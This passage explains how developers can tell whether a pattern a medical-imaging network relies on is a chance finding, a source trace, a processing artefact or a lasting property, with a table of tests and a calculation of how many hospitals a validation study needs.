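The table shows the result a developer should expect from each test for each of a pattern's four possible origins. It applies to patterns that the network relies on.

| Test | Chance in the training sample | Source trace | Processing artefact | Lasting property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a source | Pattern fails | Fails, unless the new source shares the trace and its link to the label | Holds if the new source uses the same apparatus | Usually holds, unless the new recordings lose it |
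| Predict the source from the features | No better than guessing on new images | Often succeeds | Succeeds if sources use different apparatus | Succeeds only if the objects differ between sources |
| Balance labels across sources | Pattern fails on new images anyway | Performance falls if the network was recognising the source | Little change if sources share the apparatus | Little change |
| Classify blank background | No better than guessing on new images | Often succeeds | Succeeds if the artefact extends beyond the object | No better than guessing |
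| Record the same object again | Answer may change unpredictably | Answer changes with the machine or file settings | Answer changes if the apparatus does | Answer stays the same, unless the detail is lost |
| Train without the cue | No loss on new images | Loss at the original source, little loss or a gain elsewhere | Loss wherever the apparatus is the same | Loss everywhere |

Several tests in the table give the same result for a processing artefact and a lasting property if the apparatus stays the same. Only changing the apparatus can distinguish them, so recording the same object again with different equipment is especially useful for medical images. A pattern can also depend on both the object and the apparatus, such as a real tissue texture that only one type of scanner can capture.

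Nothing in the table depends on whether a person can see the pattern. Visible cues such as grass behind a cow can mislead a network, and some tissue patterns that pathologists do not use held up across hospitals. People overlook patterns because of the limits of human eyes and habits, so overlooking a pattern is no evidence that it is spurious. But when people cannot see a pattern, they cannot notice by looking that a network has learned the wrong thing. Invisible patterns therefore need more testing, but the results should be judged by the same standard as those for visible patterns.

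### How many sites are enough?

Each new hospital is one observation of how a pattern behaves in a new environment, even if it supplies 100,000 images. Suppose a pattern fails at one hospital in five. If a developer tests it at three hospitals chosen at random, the pattern has a 51% chance of passing at all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The developer would need 14 hospitals to bring the chance of passing at every one below 5%, and few studies include that many.

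The calculation also assumes that the hospitals are a random sample of those that will use the network. In practice, they tend to be hospitals that already share data, often large teaching hospitals in rich countries with similar equipment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that no one can test the assumption that a pattern will stay the same at a new source, and compare it to a scientific theory that has so far survived every attempt to refute it. A developer can make the test stricter by choosing sites that differ in the ways most likely to matter, such as the scanner, the laboratory, the patients and the year.

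If a network passes at such sites, that supports using it where conditions vary in similar ways. It gives little reason to trust the network after a change that none of the sites had, such as a new kind of detector or a software update that sharpens every image. For example, fourteen successful tests at hospitals with the same model of scanner are very weak evidence that the network will work at a fifteenth hospital that uses a different one.
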